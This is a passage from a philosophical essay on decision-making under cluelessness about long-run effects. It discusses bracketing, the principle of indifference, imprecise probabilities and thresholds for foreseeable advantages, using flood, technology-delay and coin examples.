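Plan A is clearly better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the probability of a flood is above 2/3, and better for Cath only if it is below 1/3. Under bottom-up bracketing, the agency ignores the effects on Ben and Cath and chooses Plan A because Ann gains 1 unit. Yet Plan B's total is 9 units higher whether or not the river floods, so the choice violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its total is higher in every possible outcome.

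Top-down bracketing avoids this. Ben and Cath together get 20 from Plan B and 10 from Plan A in either case, so the comparison is clear for all three people combined, and the agency chooses Plan B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. They consider keeping the bottom-up version but using it only when the overall total is unclear. But adding a fourth person with a sufficiently uncertain stake would make the total unclear, and the agency would again choose Plan A for Ann's sake.

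### Bracketing in the delay example

Delay makes people now alive worse off by 1. For future people, the lower risk of catastrophe is worth 100, but unknown effects may add anything from −500 to +500. Delay is therefore worth between −400 and 600 to them, so it is unclear whether it is good or bad for them, or for everyone counted together. Under both versions of bracketing, the government sets future people aside and counts only the loss of 1, so it should not delay.

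The second adviser reached the same verdict by claiming that the evidence about the catastrophe was balanced. A government that sets aside what it cannot judge can reach that verdict while admitting that delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. It disregards this gain because the gain goes to people whose overall prospects it cannot compare.

The verdict may change if the catastrophe would strike people now alive. If their survival is worth 300, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 3 to them. That is more than the 1 lost by delaying, so the government should delay. If their survival is worth only 50, the gain is 0.5 and the government should still go ahead.

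The view also requires that the government can judge the side effects on the present generation. If these could change the danger to people now alive by five percentage points in either direction, the value of delay to them could be anywhere from −13 to 17. The government would then have to set aside the present generation too, and would have no one's interests left on which to base its decision.

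### How grouping changes the verdict

A planner who sorts effects instead of beneficiaries gets a different answer. The loss of 1 and the gain of 100 are both clear, so the planner sets aside only the side effects and chooses to delay because the net gain is 99.

Splitting the side effects into two sources changes the answer again. Suppose the chance that a rival state will race ahead contributes between −600 and −100, and the chance that it will slow down contributes between 100 and 600. If these amounts can vary independently, their sum can be anything from −500 to 500. But the first is always negative and the second always positive, so a planner using the bottom-up version sets neither aside.

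| What the planner sorts | What drops out | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Future people | −1 | Go ahead |
| Effects, with the side effects as one item | The side effects | 99 | Delay |
| Effects, with the side effects as two items | Nothing | −401 to 599 | None |

DiGiovanni had raised this worry about donations. A donor can say that bed nets clearly save lives and that their long-term effects are unclear. But the donor could equally pick out one way that they make a wonderful future less likely and call everything else unclear.

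Bracketing therefore needs a list of items that the planner has not chosen to get a preferred verdict. People are the natural items to list, since they are the ones who gain or lose. But delaying a technology changes who is born. Clifton, one of the paper's authors, points out in *Bracketing cluelessness: A new theory of altruistic decision-making* (2025) that the happy people who would exist only under one option can form a group in its favour, while those who would exist only under the other form a group against it. In the top-down version, these groups conflict and the planner gets no verdict.

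Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. Some part of the Earth in 2300 may contain a happy person whichever option the government chooses. If nobody can say which option makes this more likely, the planner can set the region aside. Clifton concedes that regions do not seem to matter morally. A list of regions gives planners answers but is hard to justify, and the list that is easiest to justify may give them few.

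Top-down verdicts also depend on how many people a planner considers at once. Suppose the flood case also includes Dan, who, like Ann, gets 1 from Plan A and 0 from Plan B. An agency responsible only for Ann and Ben would choose Plan A, as would one responsible only for Cath and Dan. A single agency responsible for all four would choose Plan B, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this because Ben and Cath give a clear reason for Plan B only when the planner considers them together.

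### From cluelessness to near-term good

Kollin and colleagues use bracketing to argue that altruists should usually favour near-term benefits, such as protecting children from malaria. When effects on the far future prevent altruists from judging which option is better, bracketing means setting those effects aside and choosing the option with the greater near-term benefits.

Greaves and MacAskill doubted that imprecise probabilities undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. They thought no reasonable set of probabilities would include an assignment on which work to reduce the risks of AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is too confident, because even planners who can tell whether a particular lock-in would be good or bad must also know which actions make it more likely. They cite Friederich, who gives examples of efforts that may backfire.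 Publicity about catastrophic risks, for instance, may alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm.

The argument works only where planners cannot judge whether a project would be better or worse for future people. If the possible side effects of an asteroid survey are small compared with its effect on extinction risk, future people stay in the calculation and will probably dominate it. So a planner cannot use bracketing to show that the far future is too uncertain to count, and needs evidence about the particular project instead.

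Near-term projects can also fail to get a verdict, because clear groups may conflict, as Clifton acknowledges. Clifton's example is a campaign against eating meat, which may spare farmed animals great suffering but may also leave more land to wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. Planners who are clueless about the combined effect on farmed and wild animals could build one clear group around the farmed animals and another around the wild ones, with opposite verdicts.

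### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can rank three options in a circle. Here is an example from Kollin and colleagues, again with an unknown chance of a flood:

| Plan | Ann | Ben, flood | Ben, no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

- X ranks above Y. Ann gets 1 more, and the comparison is unclear for Ben.
- Y ranks above Z. Ann gets 1 more, and the comparison is again unclear for Ben.
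- Z ranks above X. Ben gets at least 8 more, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2.

The circle arises because Ben is left out of two comparisons but not the third. A planner who believed that unknown effects cancel would avoid the circle, because each plan would have a single expected value.

Critics of circular rankings argue that they can lead planners to accept a worse plan than one they could have kept. Suppose the agency has Plan X and receives up to three offers, which end when it accepts one. The first is a version of X that is slightly worse for both people, the second is Y, and the third is Z. Working backwards, the agency sees that it would accept Z if it reached the last offer. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between the worse version of X and Y, and it takes the worse version of X because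 Ann still does better than under Y. Yet it could have kept the original X by refusing all three offers.

Kollin and colleagues reply that the agency should compare whole sequences of choices. It should first rule out any sequence whose total is clearly worse than that of another available sequence. Z's total is at least 6 higher than X's, so this rules out both keeping X to the end and accepting the worse version. The agency then applies bracketing to the remaining options, Y and Z, and chooses Y.

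This prevents the loss, but the agency has to choose Y over the worse version of X, even though bracketing ranks the worse version of X above Y when they are the only options. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they give priority to the total whenever it is clear.

They are less confident about choices that involve learning. Finding out how likely a flood is might let the agency judge the effects on Ben, but their rule does not always recommend finding out, even when it seems obvious that the agency should. That is a serious gap for long-term planners, since research may be one of their best options.

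### A defence of the bottom-up version

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the version that Kollin and colleagues reject. According to Aldred and Tremlett, this pseudonymous essay tied for second with Vinding's in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument.

*Impartial Partially* argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the original flood case, Ann could object to Plan B because it is clearly worse for her. Given what the agency knows, neither Ben nor Cath could object to either plan. Only Plan B is open to objection, so the agency should choose Plan A. On this view, impartial altruism does not require statewise dominance.

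Impartial Partially supports this view with an example from Shelly Kagan. In an endless line of people, exactly one person has each whole-number level of welfare, positive or negative. Everyone's welfare then rises by 100. Each level still has exactly one person, so a planner who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, even though everyone has gained.

Impartial Partially grants that this does not establish bottom-up bracketing. It shows that totals and patterns can hide what happens to individuals. But in the flood case, considering people one at a time hides the fact that the agency would choose Plan B whether it learned that the river would flood or that it would not. The agency knows this, so it is hard to see why not knowing whether the river will flood should make Plan A better.

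Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, questioned the claim that nobody has a complaint against Plan A. Suppose "Twiggy" is the name for whoever would get 20 under Plan B. Twiggy is Cath if the river floods and Ben if it doesn't, and gets nothing under Plan A in either case. Plan A is therefore certainly worse for Twiggy, so whether anyone has a complaint against it depends on how the planner identifies people.

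Clifton, also a judge, found the case for the bottom-up version compelling but doubted that it would guide many choices. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the planner chooses one option and will never exist otherwise. If not existing counts as zero welfare, the first option is clearly better for her, so she stays in the calculation. So do countless other possible people, some better off under one option and some under the other, and the planner probably still cannot judge which option is better overall.

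Impartial Partially replies that people who never exist have no level of welfare. But if Alice's life would be terrible, that is still a reason not to create her. If the planner cannot say how likely she is to exist, it is unclear whether this reason is strong enough to outweigh the benefit of saving someone else from malaria. Impartial Partially argues that either choice is then permissible, and that a theory should not produce a verdict where the reasons don't support one. This is a fair defence, but it gives up much of the guidance that made bracketing attractive to planners.

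DiGiovanni instead questions how much weight a bracketed verdict deserves. He still cares about the effects he sets aside, so he is not sure that the remaining reasons are as urgent as they would be if those effects cancelled. *Impartial Partially* answers that the same worry would arise even if the effects cancelled in expectation. An act that saves one life and has equal chances of an enormous benefit and an enormous harm may turn out to be a disaster, but we don't think this makes saving the life less important.

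The two cases are alike in what may actually happen, but they differ in expected value. With equal chances, the planner knows that saving the life has the higher expected value. In the delay example, a government that goes ahead to avoid a loss of 1 cannot rule out probability assignments that give delay an advantage of up to 599.

### Bracketing whole moral theories

DiGiovanni applies the idea to moral theories in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). He begins with the worry that impartial altruism cannot even condemn kicking a puppy. The kick might outrage an onlooker into working harder to prevent a catastrophe, but that work might instead make the catastrophe more likely, and nobody can weigh all such possibilities.

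Most people also give some weight to other moral views, but averaging the views may not settle what to do. In an invented example, a planner gives 90% weight to impartial altruism, on which the kick is worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and 10% to following one's conscience, on which it is worth −100. The weighted total runs from −910 to 890, so the wide range under impartial altruism leaves the planner unable to tell whether the kick is good or bad overall. DiGiovanni proposes that the planner set impartial altruism aside and follow conscience.

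DiGiovanni uses the top-down version, so the planner looks for the largest sets of theories that together give a clear answer. He argues that a theory which cannot rank two options gives no reason against either, and so should have no weight in the choice. Impartial Partially sees a tension between this argument and the top-down version, because the argument seems to support dropping such theories one by one, as in the bottom-up version.

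The problem of grouping also arises here. DiGiovanni discusses an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. Both options are permissible if she divides her moral views into two theories, but only one is if she divides the same views into four.

Bracketing theories may not favour the near term either. Suppose the government divides its weight between the view that unknown effects cancel and bracketing by beneficiary. The advantage of delay is 99 on the first view and −1 on the second. If both figures are on the same scale, the government should delay as long as it gives the first view more than 1% of the weight. DiGiovanni replies to such arguments that the figures are not on the same scale, because the reasons for exact probabilities about the far future are much weaker than the reasons for bracketing. A planner who finds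 those probabilities more credible will not accept that reply.

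## When ignorance of good and bad effects counts as balanced

Planners who claim that unknown effects cancel, unlike those who bracket them, need the good and bad effects to be equally probable. They rarely have data on these probabilities, so they have to derive equal probabilities from their ignorance.

### Different ways of dividing the possibilities

They rely on the principle of indifference. As Greaves states it for mutually exclusive propositions, if you have no more reason to believe one than another, you should give them equal probability. For example, if you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, and not whether the coin is fair, you should give heads a probability of one half.

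Lenman objects that the expected-value reply depends on this principle, which he thinks is false. Greaves accepts that the reply depends on some version of it. Imagine someone who is 90% sure that helping the old lady would bring about the future dictator and that walking on would prevent him, but who admits she has no reason to think this rather than the reverse. Without a principle of this kind, we would have no grounds for criticising her.

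If we give equal probability to each possibility we know nothing about, the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. Suppose the government knows nothing about how the next thousand years will go. If it divides the possible futures into good and bad, a bad future has a probability of one half. If it divides them into extinction, tyranny, stagnation and flourishing, with the first three counted as bad, the probability is three quarters. If flourishing is worth 10,000 and every bad future is worth 0, the expected value falls from 5,000 to 2,500, although the government has learned nothing.

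Greaves thinks it is hardest to find one natural way of dividing up the possibilities when a quantity varies continuously. Suppose a rival state will take between one and four years to catch up. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it will take less than two and a half years. We can just as naturally describe the rival's speed, which is between a quarter of the work and all of it per year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, that chance rises to 80%.

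Greaves reports that many philosophers have given up the principle for this reason. They often hold that we need observed frequencies or known mechanisms to know what probabilities to assign.

The problem is less serious when a planner only wants to compare two options. Suppose the government considers four possible futures for delay and the same four for going ahead, and treats the 16 combinations as equally likely. In three of them, delay leads to flourishing and going ahead leads to something bad, and in three others the reverse happens. With only two categories, good and bad, there would be four combinations, one favouring delay and one favouring going ahead. The difference *p* − *q* is zero with either set of categories.

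This works only if the government divides the futures of both options in the same way. Suppose it lists extinction, tyranny, stagnation and flourishing under delay, but only good and bad under going ahead. Delay is better in one of the eight combinations and worse in three, so the difference in expected value is (1/8 − 3/8) × 10,000 = −2,500. This mistake is easy to make because officials who have spent years studying delay will have a longer list of ways for it to go wrong.

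Matching the divisions doesn't help when the question is whether survival is good. The earlier argument that survival has an expected value of zero depended on dividing futures into two groups, good and bad. Suppose the government distinguishes tyranny by humans from tyranny by machines, values each at −10,000, and gives each the same probability as a flourishing future worth 10,000. The expected value of survival is then about −3,333.

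### A restricted principle

Greaves replies that a false general principle can have true special cases. The coin toss seems to be one, since any probability other than one half would be arbitrary. She also points to medicine, where statisticians need starting probabilities to work out from a trial how likely a treatment is to help, and the standard choice is to spread them evenly. Someone who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for following their doctor's advice.

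The medical example shows that indifference can be reasonable, but it gives long-term planners limited support. After a trial with thousands of patients, the starting probabilities hardly matter because the data outweigh them. Planners get no such data about effects centuries ahead, so their conclusions may depend almost entirely on their starting probabilities.

Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks we can recognise some of the cases it covers, including the road crossing. Mason is less hopeful about a justification and concedes in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that we cannot defend the principle independently.

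Some consequentialists think they can avoid the principle. They say that a story about a future dictator is no reason against saving a child until someone shows that saving the child makes the dictator more likely. This is a sensible reply to idle speculation, but anyone who concludes that the total expected value is still one life saved has assumed that the dictator is equally likely either way. Without that assumption, they are setting the unknown effects aside, which is bracketing.

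### Yim's objection

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. Greaves treats helping an old lady across the road as a simple case. Suppose future research shows that old ladies often tell their grandchildren about kind strangers, and that children who hear such stories grow up to be more charitable. Some of those children may then join the effective altruism movement and face the choices that Greaves calls complex. So helping the old lady also has systematic effects that nobody knows how to weigh. Yim expects the same of most actions that affect other people.

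This story has no equally plausible counterpart, since an old lady is much less likely to inspire her grandchildren by telling them that a stranger walked past her. Friederich adds that someone who helps the old lady is more likely to become friends with her, or to fall in love with her son, than someone who walks on. So even in Greaves's favourite example, the probabilities of later events are not exactly equal.

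Friederich concludes that exact equality is too strict a test. He calls cluelessness simple if we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be *substantially* better than the other's. This fits how most people think about the road crossing, but it no longer guarantees that the effects add exactly zero. Suppose helping raises the chance that a grandchild devotes her life to some large cause by one in 100,000. If her work could do up to 1,000,000 units of good or as much harm, and nobody can say which, it could add anything from −10 to 10 units to the expected value of helping, which could outweigh the 1 unit gained from a safe crossing.

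Yim's example shows that an ordinary act can have both kinds of effect, but it doesn't show that Greaves is wrong about the altered conceptions, where the counterpart stories still match. A planner can therefore apply her argument to some of an act's effects but not others. For the government, the altered births may contribute zero while rival states' response remains unclear.

### A coin you know to be fair and a coin you know nothing about

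So far, "no more reason to believe one than the other" has covered two different situations. De Cooman and Miranda (2008) distinguish them with a coin toss in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*. You might know that the coin and the way of tossing it are perfectly symmetrical, or you might know nothing about the coin, which could be fair, heavily weighted or even two-headed.

Suppose someone offers you a choice of two bets on a coin toss. One wins you a euro on heads and loses you a euro on tails, and the other does the reverse. If you know the coin is fair, you should be indifferent, because the bets are equally good. If you know nothing about the coin, De Cooman and Miranda think you should be undecided, because you have no reason to prefer either bet and no reason to think them equal.

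A planner who must use a single probability for heads cannot express this difference. In both situations, swapping heads and tails leaves the planner's evidence unchanged, so it should leave the probabilities unchanged too. The only single probability for heads that meets this condition is one half. De Cooman and Miranda therefore think the principle of indifference treats a lack of reasons to decide as if it were a reason for indifference.

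With a set of probabilities, the two situations come apart:

- If you know that the coin is fair, the set contains only one half. Every probability in it stays the same when you exchange heads and tails. De Cooman and Miranda call this strong invariance.
- If you know nothing about the coin, the set might contain every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Exchanging heads and tails turns 0.3 into 0.7 and 0.7 into 0.3, so the set as a whole stays the same although most of its members change. This is weak invariance.

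The difference matters if someone adds one cent to the bet on heads. If you know that the coin is fair, you should now take that bet over the other. With the wider set, the bet on heads might be better than the other by 81 cents or worse by 79, so the extra cent doesn't settle which bet to take.

The range of −500 to +500 for the unknown effects of delay has only weak invariance. Exchanging the two options reverses the sign of each possible effect but leaves the range as a whole unchanged. The range can therefore be symmetrical without telling the government how the two options compare.

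Lenman similarly thought it sophistry to treat an expected value of zero the same whether we know that an act has no important effects or have no idea what its effects are. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, likewise objects that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing risk, where we know the chances, with uncertainty, where we don't.

A defender of equal probabilities can reply that the two situations call for different attitudes but not different choices. You would pay to examine the unknown coin before betting, but would gain nothing by examining the fair one. This reply explains part of the difference, but it still depends on the claim that one half is the right probability for the unknown coin, which Greaves accepts and De Cooman and Miranda reject.

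### A swap test

Planners can check whether their evidence is even weakly symmetrical by swapping the names of the two options throughout it and asking whether any piece of evidence becomes more or less credible.

| Original claim | Claim with the options exchanged | Does its credibility change? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the old lady changes who conceives a child that evening | Walking on changes who conceives a child that evening | No |
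| Helping her inspires an onlooker to be kind | Walking on inspires an onlooker to be kind | Yes |
| Delaying the technology leads to the birth of a dictator | Going ahead leads to the birth of a dictator | No, if the story depends only on the timing of conceptions |
| Delaying the technology gives a rival time to overtake | Going ahead gives a rival time to overtake | Yes |

When an effect fails the test, the planner has some evidence about how it depends on the choice. If that evidence points clearly one way, the effect is foreseeable. If it points both ways, as with the former employee's tip and the crease in the envelope, the planner faces complex cluelessness. Failing the test therefore does not mean that the effect favours either option overall.

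An effect can count as balanced because the planner understands why the options are alike, or because nobody has looked for a difference. The first reason is better, and it applies to changes in who is conceived. We know roughly how a few seconds' delay changes which child a couple conceives, and nothing in that process makes a dictator more likely after one choice than after the other. Two drugs with unfamiliar names would also count as balanced for someone who had read nothing about either, but an hour in a library might reveal a difference. So before planners treat an effect as balanced, they should ask whether they know of a process that works the same way under both options.

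The hardest case is the catch-all claim that delay might have some enormous effect nobody has thought of. The same claim about going ahead is just as credible. But the government knows that going ahead would put a new device in millions of hands, and that delay would require new controls on research. People disagree about whether such facts are evidence about effects nobody has imagined.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

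Friederich explains why some unknown effects balance and others don't by looking at how actions cause them. He uses a distinction that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it would survive most such changes. The link between a light switch and a lamp is fairly insensitive, because the switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room.

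Now suppose that helping the old lady alters the traffic so that two people meet and later have a son, Max. If one of the parents had taken another street, or another driver had left a minute later, Max might never have existed. Effects this sensitive to small changes usually involve simple cluelessness, because nobody can trace them far enough to see which choice they favour.

Friederich adds that it would be arbitrary to call the helper *the* cause of Max's existence, since the same could be said of countless other people on the road. He thinks that holding people responsible for all such effects would make it impossible to assess actions by their consequences. Someone comparing expected values doesn't need this argument about responsibility, as long as nobody can tell which choice makes a good outcome more likely.

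Insensitive links are easier to anticipate, so they tend to give us real reasons on both sides. A couple deciding whether to have children know that parents often find a sense of purpose and often worry about money, but the couple may have no idea which effect will outweigh the other.

Insensitive causes and complex cluelessness do not always go together, and Friederich gives a counterexample. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat when she comes to a fork in the road, with no signpost or other clue to which road leads to the harbour. The link between her choice and catching the boat is insensitive, because the right road will get her there in almost any circumstances. But she has no reason to prefer either road, so her cluelessness is simple. Friederich notes that the case is somewhat artificial, since a real traveller would probably notice a few conflicting clues.

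Alice's case shows that ignorance about a reliable cause can be balanced, regardless of the stakes. Even if the fate of humanity depended on her catching the boat, she would have no reason to prefer the left road.

Planners who try to shape the far future are rarely in her position. They can't act directly on the world a century from now, so they need a chain of insensitive links to carry the effect forward. Friederich traces such a chain for research on reflecting sunlight. Researchers find out whether the method is feasible, policy makers learn of the option and draw up plans, aircraft or other vehicles release particles into the upper atmosphere, the particles reflect sunlight, and temperatures fall. Several of these steps have other systematic effects, such as weaker resolve to cut emissions and changes in rainfall caused by the particles.

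The side effects arise from causes just as reliable as the intended ones and fail the swap test, so the planner can't treat them like the altered conceptions on the day of the road crossing. Friederich concludes that deliberate attempts to shape the far future are prone to backfire. He finds the same problem in climate policies that look harmless. Subsidies for wind and solar power alone may cut emissions quickly, but by excluding nuclear power and carbon capture, they may make it very costly to eliminate emissions entirely.

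He is more optimistic about near-term projects, because people can study their side effects. GiveWell examined whether handing out bed nets makes mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, harms local net sellers, creates unequal treatment within communities or draws skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. A comparable study of reflecting sunlight would be difficult, since even a small trial might make people less willing to cut emissions.

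Friederich chose his examples to illustrate the problem and didn't count the successes, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often efforts to prevent catastrophe backfire. A possible side effect may also be smaller than the intended effect. If research on reflecting sunlight cooled the planet by one degree but also weakened emissions cuts, adding a tenth of a degree of warming, it would still lower temperatures overall.

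### Whether discoveries break the symmetry

DiGiovanni thinks that a planner can't rely on symmetry even for effects that nobody has thought of. He imagines someone who is considering a campaign to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have feelings. His argument has four steps:

- Suppose that the catch-all contributes equally to the value of campaigning and of not campaigning.
- You then discover a new way in which the campaign could do harm, so that possibility moves out of the catch-all and onto your list.
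- You now have to reassess what remains. Perhaps you should be more optimistic, because the catch-all contains one fewer bad surprise. Perhaps you should be more pessimistic, because where there was one bad surprise there may be others. These reasons are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, so the symmetry is gone.
- It is also very unclear how likely you were to make a discovery of this kind. The difference in value between the two options should therefore be highly imprecise.

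Planners who use exact probabilities can reply that a rational planner's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were lower, the planner should already have lowered the estimate.

Suppose the government estimates the unknown effects of delay at exactly zero and plans a year of research. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the research will lower the estimate to −150 and a 75% chance that the research will raise it to 50. The average is (0.25 × −150) + (0.75 × 50) = 0. The government is certain that its estimate will move away from zero, but it has no reason to change it today. Similarly, it is reasonable to treat two sealed envelopes of money alike before you open them, even though you will almost certainly find more in one than in the other.

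DiGiovanni answers that this reply assumes a precise estimate. We have reasons to expect good discoveries and reasons to expect bad ones, and these reasons don't seem exactly balanced. If we treat them as balanced when we could suspend judgment, we add precision that our evidence doesn't support.

The range from −500 to +500 illustrates his point. On a probability assignment that puts the unknown effects at −500, the later estimates average −500, and the same holds for +500 and every value in between. All these assignments satisfy the rule, so the rule doesn't require the government to start from zero. But the argument from discovery doesn't show that zero was the wrong starting point either. A planner who understands why two options are alike can expect to learn more and still give them equal probabilities today. Whether zero was the right starting point depends on whether the planner had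 a good reason for choosing it.

The averaging rule also applies most clearly to evidence about possibilities that the planner has already listed. The philosopher Pettigrew finds that the usual arguments about how to respond to new evidence agree with one another, but support several different rules for responding to new possibilities. One well-known proposal keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged, but Steele and Stefansson argue that rationality does not always require this. A planner can partly avoid the problem by assigning probabilities to broad descriptions, such as "we discover something that favours delay".

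*What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, a question on the EA Forum, raises a different challenge to DiGiovanni. The representor is the set of probability assignments that a planner allows. Any specific reason to think that the catch-all favours one option, such as a particular way for a plan to backfire or a bias in how people find new ideas, is something the planner has already thought of, so it belongs on the list of known considerations. The planner then has no reason to think that what remains in the catch-all favours either option, so it is hard to see why they should allow probability assignments on which it does.

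DiGiovanni replies that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, whether or not they use exact ones. The challenge counts against his claim that the catch-all itself is a source of imprecision, but it doesn't restore the 99. If the government can't say how a bias in its own thinking affects the comparison, moving that bias from the catch-all to the list of known considerations leaves the total just as unclear.

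### Whether the unknowns are lopsided

The unknown effects might also favour one option overall. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* quotes Brian Tomasik's example of starting fights with strangers in the street. Almost every important consideration we can think of counts against it, so Tomasik expects most of those we haven't thought of to count against it too.

*An Evolutionary Argument* objects that the considerations we know about may not be a fair sample. People who already dislike violence may more easily think of reasons against fighting, while tribal instincts may make us too quick to think of reasons in favour. The essay argues that if we can't tell which bias is stronger, we shouldn't assume that they cancel. This is a reason to be less confident in Tomasik's inference, but to reject it entirely, we would have to think that the known considerations might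 be no guide to the unknown ones, or even a misleading one. That is harder to believe about street fights than about the far future. The known considerations about delaying a technology are also much more mixed, so the government would have less to extrapolate from.

A more general reason to expect lopsided effects is that random changes to a working system mostly harm it. Many more arrangements of a watch's parts would leave it broken than would make it keep better time. Most genetic mutations that affect an organism's chances of survival reduce them. If civilisation is similar, the option that disturbs it more will tend to have worse unknown effects.

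Suppose each unknown disturbance has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good. Its expected value is −20. If delay causes ten more disturbances than going ahead, delay's advantage falls from 99 to −101, so the government should go ahead. If going ahead causes ten more, delay's advantage grows to 299. The government therefore has to judge which option would cause more disturbances, which is not obvious. A new technology may change how everyone works, but a ban may require inspections, treaties and a larger police force.

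The comparison with a watch is also doubtful. Governments don't choose policies at random, and they can often repeal those that turn out badly. A society with a 10% chance of catastrophe is also not clearly a working system, and a change is more likely to help a system that is going wrong than one that is working.

Another argument starts from dangers that people failed to foresee. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), imagines asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have left out engineered pandemics and also nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks in the next century at 1 in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and about thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

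Unknown risks may therefore be larger than most of the known ones, but they matter to the government's choice only if they differ between the options. If there is a 1 in 30 chance of an unforeseen catastrophe whether or not the government delays, the benefit of delay falls from 100 to about 97, and delay is still better by about 96. For delay to be the worse option, it would have to raise the unforeseen risk by almost a full percentage point. Delay could just as easily lower that risk, since Ord expects most of the unforeseen danger to come from new technologies.

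Past surprises also include large benefits. Friederich recalls William Vogt and Paul Ehrlich, who warned in 1948 and 1968 that growing populations would lead to disaster. Catastrophes on the scale they predicted didn't occur, and progress in farming seems to have been a major reason. Life expectancy rose instead, while child mortality and extreme poverty fell. Someone who counted only unforeseen dangers would have been too pessimistic about the technologies that made this possible.

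This record can't show whether unforeseen effects tend to be good or bad, because nobody would have survived to record a surprise that caused extinction. Such surprises would be missing however likely they were. A planner who has other evidence that unforeseen dangers are more common under one option should count that difference as a foreseeable asymmetry, even without knowing what the dangers are. Nuclear engineers similarly add safety margins for faults they can't name, because they know that a reactor can fail in ways they haven't listed and that a thicker wall would contain many of those failures.

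## How large a foreseeable advantage must be to decide

A foreseeable advantage may outweigh the unknown effects even when a planner cannot show that those effects are balanced. In the delay example, the foreseeable advantage is 99. Whether that is enough depends on what the unknown effects might add and on the rule the government uses to compare its options.

### Thresholds for the delay example

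If the unknown effects cancel exactly, any foreseeable advantage above 0 is enough to decide. If the evidence supports some other single figure for their net effect, the threshold shifts to offset it. A government that expects the unknown effects of delay to subtract 200 should delay only for a foreseeable advantage of more than 200.

Now suppose the unknown effects may add anything from −500 to +500. Under the maximality rule, delay is better only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible probability assignment. If the government follows this rule, the foreseeable advantage of delay must exceed 500, so 99 is not enough.

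This threshold depends only on the unfavourable end of the range. If the unknown effects could add anything from −300 to 700, delay would need an advantage of more than 300. If they could add anything from −50 to 5,000, it would need an advantage of more than 50.

The government can therefore reach the threshold by finding larger benefits or by narrowing the range. The 500 came from multiplying a 10% chance that the choice matters greatly in some unimagined way by an average effect of up to 5,000. If the government could show that this chance is below 1.98%, an advantage of 99 would be enough. But few people could say confidently whether such a chance is 2% or 10%.

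### Why slight evidence may not settle the choice

Even the smallest improvement decides between equally good options, but it need not decide between options that cannot be compared, as in the choice between nets and wishes. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives the example of Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Art offers creative freedom, banking offers financial security and travel, and neither career seems better for her overall. But they don't seem equally good either, because an extra $1,000 on the artist's salary would not make that career seem better. Philosophers call such a small improvement a sweetening, and say that Patricia's comparison is insensitive to it.

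The government's comparison is insensitive in the same way. If the government finds a further benefit of delay worth 10, the total runs from −391 to 609, which still doesn't settle whether to delay. The further benefit would have to exceed 401 for delay to be better on every assignment.

This is a problem for the common advice to follow whatever slight evidence there is. Suppose some historians think that delays like this one have helped slightly more often than they have hurt, and the government values that evidence at 5. Adding 5 raises both ends of the range but leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. The 5 would decide the choice only if all the other considerations balanced exactly, and whether they do is in dispute.

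Another common reply is that no two options are ever incomparable, because we always have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. The government has to either delay or go ahead, for example, but that isn't a reason to delay rather than go ahead.

However, new evidence can make conflicting clues irrelevant instead of just sweetening an option. In the two-envelope example, the extra pound did not settle the conflict between the employee's tip and the crease. A receipt listing both sums would make those clues irrelevant, even if the sums differed by only a pound. So the advice to follow the evidence is sound only when the evidence replaces the conflicting clues rather than adding to them.

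### The case for a single probability

The difficulty would disappear if every planner had one probability for each possibility. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people do. Suppose someone will offer you two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other, and you know from the start that both are coming:

- Bet A wins you $15 if the claim is false and loses you $10 if it is true.
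- Bet B wins you $15 if the claim is true and loses you $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets earns you $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If you have a single probability *p* for the claim, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. These add up to 5, so at least one bet is always worth taking.

If you allow every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50. Under the maximality rule, you may then refuse the first bet and later the second, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of $5.

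The obvious remedy is to choose a plan for both bets in advance. Taking both is $5 better than refusing both on every assignment, so you rule out refusing both. But suppose you have refused Bet A and are now considering Bet B. Your plan requires you to take it, although someone with the same evidence who was never offered Bet A may refuse. Elga finds this unacceptable, because the two of you face the same bet and differ only in an earlier offer that no longer affects anything either of you cares about.

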